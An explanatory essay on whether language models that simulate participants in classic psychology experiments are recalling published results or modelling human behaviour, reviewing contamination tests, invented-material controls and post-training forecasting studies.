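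This reversal might mean that the order of difficulty in the first test came from exposure to the published sentences. It could just as well come from the particular sentences used, since there are only 12 of each kind and some of the new verbs fit their group loosely ("turned in" means "went to bed" when it has no object). Results from human studies also differ somewhat on the order, so neither result is clearly wrong.

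The garden path test is better evidence than the submersion version because of its controls, which are the same sentences with a comma added. The two smallest models tended to call both versions ungrammatical, and without the controls this could have been mistaken for the human effect. But the new sentences follow the same template as the old ones, including the phrase "that was large and green" in the middle. They rule out recall of particular sentences, but not a learned association between that template and the answer "ungrammatical."

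### New general-knowledge questions

In the wisdom-of-crowds study, the simulation's main flaw remained with new questions. Aher and colleagues took five questions from an earlier human study and added five of their own, including one about the melting point of gold. They wrote in the prompt that the simulated person could not look anything up and should guess if unsure.

When people guessed the melting point of aluminum, their median answer was 240 degrees Celsius, and the middle half of their answers spanned 532 degrees. Most of the people simulated by text-davinci-002 gave the exact correct answer, 660. Aher and colleagues call this hyper-accuracy distortion.

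On each of the five new questions, at least half of text-davinci-002's simulated people gave the same answer. That answer was correct for human ribs, gold's melting point, the speed of light and the keys on a piano, but for a dog's chromosomes it was 38, when the right number is 78. The simulated answers were too uniform as well as too accurate, and they came from the same model that simulated the Milgram subjects. The older davinci model, which had not been trained to follow instructions and answer truthfully, gave much more varied guesses. Aher and colleagues suspect that this training caused the distortion, though they note that OpenAI has not released the details of the models.

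An early version of their paper contains a similar case. They asked simulated people how much they would pay for a lottery ticket, and invented a currency, the "foon," so that the model couldn't have read this exact version of the question. In pilot runs with text-davinci-002, more than 99 percent of the simulated people offered exactly the ticket's expected value, although many real people would pay less. Most still offered that amount after Aher and colleagues rewrote the instructions to discourage it. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) measures a related distortion called hyper-rationality, in which simulated players of economic games make choices closer to the most profitable option than real players do.

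New questions and an invented currency can stop a model from repeating an old study's answers, but they can't stop it from giving its characters knowledge that real people lack. This was easy to spot in the crowd study, because most people don't know the melting point of gold. A similar problem would be hard to spot in the obedience study, because if the model gave its characters the behavior it had learned to associate with such experiments, the simulation would look more human.

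## How can researchers tell remembering a finding from simulating people?

Researchers can reword a study, as Aher and colleagues did in the submersion version, to check whether a language model is repeating something it has read. They have also tested what models remember about a study's materials and compared models' predictions with results published only after the models were trained.

### Changing the material

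In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed that small changes can make language models fail tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. In one standard test, someone finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate," and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that she thinks it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model gave the same answer, even though the person could now see the popcorn.

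Ullman could tell the model was wrong because the new story had a correct answer, which a rewritten obedience study lacks. If fewer simulated subjects obey in the new version, the model may no longer be able to rely on memorized results, or it may have correctly predicted that people would behave differently.

Bose avoids part of this problem by independently varying whether the prompt names the experiment and whether it uses the textbook material or invented material with the same structure. For example, a prompt might call the task a replication of the Asch conformity experiment or present it as routine. In the Asch task, five scripted participants all give the same wrong answer before the model answers. The textbook material asks which lines match in length, and the invented material replaces the lines with strings of symbols.

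These are the results for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, when the prompt gave it no personality:

| Effect | People | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Anchoring | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Framing | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Sunk cost | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

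Conformity is the share of answers that follow the group's mistake. Anchoring is how far an estimate moves toward an arbitrary number in the question, where 1 means it moves all the way. Framing is how much more often the model prefers a safe option to a gamble when the prompt describes the outcomes as gains instead of losses. Sunk cost is how much more often the model continues a failing project when money has already been spent on it.

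In the Asch task, gpt-oss-120B never went along with the group when the prompt didn't name the experiment. When the prompt named it, the model conformed in 83.3 percent of trials, more than twice the human rate, and in those responses it stated the correct answer before giving the group's wrong one. Two of Meta's Llama models almost never conformed with either prompt. The name may have led gpt-oss-120B to draw on memorized accounts of what Asch's subjects did, but the word "conformity" in the prompt may also have acted as an instruction to conform. Bose suggests separating these explanations by giving the model a wrong label for the experiment, but has not yet run that test.

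The Llama models behaved differently when Bose added a sentence describing the participant as warm, cooperative and fond of group harmony. When the prompt named the study, Llama 3.3 70B now conformed in 46.2 percent of trials on the textbook lines but 3.8 percent on the invented symbols, as one would expect if it was recalling the specific experiment. The rate for gpt-oss-120B fell much less, from 96.7 to 85.8 percent, which Bose considers consistent with a more general mechanism. But without the agreeable personality, the same model's rate fell by more than half on the invented material. The added sentence is also close to an instruction to agree with the group, so some of the remaining conformity may be simple instruction-following.

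Testing a model on invented material removes its knowledge of the subject along with its memory of the experiment, and either loss can change the result. In the anchoring tests, the model ignored the arbitrary number on general-knowledge questions and gave the answer it had learned, but it adopted the number almost completely when asked about invented quantities. As Bose points out, the number was then the only information available, so using it was arguably rational.

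In Bose's study, the framing effect was larger in an invented scenario than in the textbook one about a disease outbreak. A model that only recalled the textbook percentages should show a larger effect in the textbook scenario. Bose's design can't rule out structural knowledge, because the model could still have learned that framing experiments are supposed to produce a difference. Each version also used only one scenario, so the increase may come from the particular story.

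The model's training data almost certainly included the famous sunk-cost effect, yet no prompt produced it. The textbook questions also produced no anchoring, even when the experiment was named. Training on descriptions of a finding is therefore not enough to make a model reproduce it. This weakens any argument that a model must be repeating Milgram's results simply because they were in its training data. The sunk-cost result is slightly less striking, though, because the prompts stated that abandoning the project was more cost-effective.

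Bose's fifth experiment served mostly as a warning that refusals can distort results. The model had to divide points between its own group and another, with membership based on a trivial criterion. People usually favor their own group in this task, but the model often refused to do it. With no personality in the prompt, naming the study raised the refusal rate from 14.4 to 23.8 percent for the textbook groups but lowered it from 19.4 to 10.0 percent for the invented ones. Any measure of favoritism then covers only the remaining answers, which may be unrepresentative in a different way in each condition. Bose nearly missed this because the program didn't recognize the curly apostrophes in the refusals and initially counted the refusals as unreadable answers. A new Milgram simulation would have the same problem if it used a current model that sometimes declines to write about torture.

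Bose tested more than one family of models only on the Asch task, so the other patterns may be specific to gpt-oss-120B. Bose did not test Milgram's experiment.

### Testing what the model remembers

Researchers can also test for memory directly, for instance by asking the models, as Barrie and Törnberg did with 14 of them. Han, Song and colleagues (2025) used more precise tests in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*. They asked 21 models about four widely used questionnaires on personality, values, morality and "dark" traits such as narcissism.

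| Test | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce an item from its number (similarity to the real text) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 for a generic description of the trait |
| Fill in an item's missing keyword (success rate) | 0.39 | 0.79 | No clean baseline |
| Name the trait that an item measures (1 is perfect) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.20 for guessing among five traits |
| Choose answers that hit a target score (average error) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73 for random answers on a five-point scale |

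Han and colleagues conclude that models are strongly contaminated, especially by the most popular questionnaires, but their tests don't all support this equally well. When asked to reproduce an item, models on average came no closer to the real text than a generic description of the trait would. They were nearly perfect at naming the trait an item measures, but that isn't good evidence of memory either, because someone who had never seen the questionnaire could guess that "I see myself as someone who is reserved" measures extraversion. The evidence is stronger for GPT-5, which filled in the exact keyword for nearly four in five items and came much closer to the real text than the generic description did.

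The last two rows of the table still matter for simulations, whatever explains them, because a model that can identify what a test measures and produce any score on request could give its characters the scores a researcher seems to expect. Han and colleagues told the models which score to aim for, so they did not test whether models do this unprompted.

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, combined memory tests with rewording to test six models on MMLU, a public collection of multiple-choice exam questions. When they reworded 100 questions, average accuracy fell from 61.5 to 56.4 percent, and it fell to 54.5 percent when they also replaced the names of key people or things with indirect descriptions. But GPT-4o did slightly better with the indirect descriptions than with the original questions, while Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B each lost 14.6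 points.

In another test, Reddy and Karmakar hid one of the wrong answers to a question and asked the model to restore it. A student who understands the subject can work out the right answer, but has little chance of guessing the exact wording of a wrong one. DeepSeek-R1 never restored a hidden answer exactly, but in 76.6 percent of cases its response shared at least half of the words. They call this distributed memorization, meaning that the model has stored what the questions are about but not their wording. They argue that rewording the questions can expose verbatim memory, but that detecting distributed memory requires genuinely new material.

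The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it rests on DeepSeek-R1 alone, and that model's results look odd. It answered only 29.2 percent of the original questions correctly, when guessing among four options would give 25 percent. It also never filled in a missing word from a question, which the other five models did at least half the time. The program may have misread its output. If DeepSeek-R1 wrote long responses where the program expected a short phrase, they could contain many of the right words by chance but never match exactly.

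If Reddy and Karmakar are right, the submersion version would not detect distributed memory because it follows the same plot as Milgram's experiment. Memory tests can show that a model knows a study, but not that this knowledge caused its simulated subjects' behavior.

### Results published after training

A model can't recall a result that didn't exist, or wasn't public, when its training ended. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used this fact in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments with representative samples of Americans, covering 476 effects and 105,165 participants. A typical experiment of this sort compares the answers of people who saw a message with those of people who saw a different message or none.

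The method resembles a Turing Experiment. GPT-4 was given a description of a person, the message and the survey question, and estimated how that person would respond. Hewitt and colleagues then compared the simulated answers between conditions to get a predicted effect for each experiment. Across all the experiments, the correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.85, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. For unpublished studies that could not have been in GPT-4's training data, it was 0.90. If GPT-4 had relied on recalling published results, its predictions should have been worse for these studies.

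A high correlation doesn't mean that the predicted effects were the right size. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is 1 even though every prediction is double the real effect. GPT-4 was good at picking the more persuasive message, but Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology, commenting on the version of the study that later appeared in *Nature*, notes that its predicted effects were about double the real ones. He adds that GPT-4 was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples, and that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts worked better than using either alone.

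In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, the economist Eva Vivalt (2026) later ran a similar test with newer studies and models. The studies were registered, and their results first became public in 2026, after the models' training data ended. After screening, the test covered 673 effects from 33 papers. Vivalt reports the size of the errors instead of correlations, which can be high even when predictions have the wrong scale. The best model's median error was 0.054 standard deviations and its average error was 0.093, so some predictions must have missed by much more. The models did substantially better than forecasting either no effect or the average effect from other papers of the period.

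These two studies are the best evidence that language models can produce correct answers about human behavior that weren't in their training data. But Vivalt asked the models to forecast a study's effect, which doesn't require simulating participants, so a model could forecast well and still simulate participants unconvincingly.

A new study can also closely resemble old ones. A model trained on reports of hundreds of persuasion experiments can predict the result of the next one fairly well. Knowledge of such patterns is a legitimate skill when the aim is to predict new experiments, and researchers can test how far it extends by comparing predictions with new human data. So far they have done this mostly for short surveys and experiments like those in Vivalt's sample. Both are very different from Milgram's experiment, in which a participant had to decide whether to press a switch while someone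 pounded on the wall.

### Can anyone tell the difference in principle?

Barrie and Törnberg doubt that researchers can tell memory from simulation by watching what models do. They were criticizing an experiment in which agents run by language models met in random pairs and each chose a word. Both agents gained 100 points if their words matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Eventually all the agents settled on one word, which the original researchers described as the spontaneous emergence of a social convention. Barrie and Törnberg reply that the agents might be behaving like people or reproducing what the models learned about such games, and that the outcome would look the same either way.

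A disguised game keeps its recognizable structure, so a researcher would have to invent an entirely new one. The researcher would also need a new model of human behavior in that game and evidence that the model was correct. Barrie and Törnberg call the problem intractable unless researchers strictly control the training data. They mention looking inside the language model for signs of recognition, or measuring how predictable a prompt's text is to it, but leave open whether either would help in simulations like these.

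The original researchers, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, disagree in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). They asked models whether the prompt described a game against one player or a whole population, and the models always answered that there was one opponent. The models recommended sticking with the first word that worked, which would have left different pairs stuck on different words. The agents must therefore have done something other than follow the strategy they could recite.

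Their experiments with committed minorities are even more persuasive. After a population had agreed on a word, a small group of agents that always used a different one could overturn it. An agent following a memorized script toward agreement should have kept the established word. Similar reversals appear in the published research on people, but each agent had access only to its own past rounds, which could not reveal that the experiment was about minorities.

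Flint Ashery and colleagues also argue more generally that a model that recognizes a game may still follow the prompt literally, without using what it knows about the game. They admit that this is difficult to test conclusively. Bose's sunk cost results fit the idea, since naming this famous effect in the prompt did nothing to produce it.

But their defense depends on the kind of experiment. They chose a game in which any word could win, so an agent couldn't learn which one to pick from earlier research. They accept that the Ultimatum Game is different because its human outcome is well known. In informal tests in early 2024, most models' explanations attributed their choices in that game to the existing literature. A model's explanation of its own choices is weak evidence, but the concession matters here because Aher and colleagues simulated that game too. Milgram's experiment is at least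 as vulnerable to memorization, since nearly every account of it reports the result.

Barrie and Törnberg are right that one successful replication can't distinguish remembering from simulating, but a set of related experiments sometimes can. Llama 3.3 70B's conformity almost vanished when symbols replaced the lines, which should not have happened if the model had a general tendency to give in to groups.

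### Which claims depend on the answer?

The economist John Horton defends simulated subjects by comparing them with the models economists already use. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), he calls the simulated person *homo silicus*, after *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economic theory. Economists learn from giving *homo economicus* a budget and preferences and working out what he would do, even though they don't believe he exists. Horton proposes using language models in a similar way, to try out studies and find ideas that researchers can then test on people.

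Contamination does limited harm when researchers use a model to suggest hypotheses and then test them on people. If the model suggests a bad hypothesis because it has read too many psychology papers, the human study will expose the mistake, after wasting some time and money. The danger is greater when nobody runs the human study. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers have little guidance on when simulated participants support valid conclusions about human behavior. They also distinguish exploratory from confirmatory research, which matters here because a simulation good enough to suggest an idea may not be good enough to confirm it.

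Anyone who claims that a model can predict new experiments needs to rule out, as Vivalt did, that the model was trained on the results. The same applies to anyone who uses a model in place of people where an experiment would be unethical.

Memorization is less of a worry for a researcher who wants to know what a model has absorbed about people, because the influence of published psychology is part of what they are studying. It would still be a mistake to conclude that the model learned something from ordinary behavior when it came from a textbook. A simulation's failures to match human behavior are also informative, whether or not the model had memorized the findings. For example, the simulated crowd that gave the correct melting point of aluminum was unlike a human crowd, wherever the answer came from.

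Prior knowledge can contaminate experiments on humans too. Barrie and Törnberg cite research finding that, in coordination games, economics students were more likely than others to reach the outcome that theory predicts. Many people today have heard of Milgram, and some might refuse to give the shocks for that reason. A simulation would have to include such people to represent present-day volunteers accurately, but exclude them to represent Milgram's 40 men.
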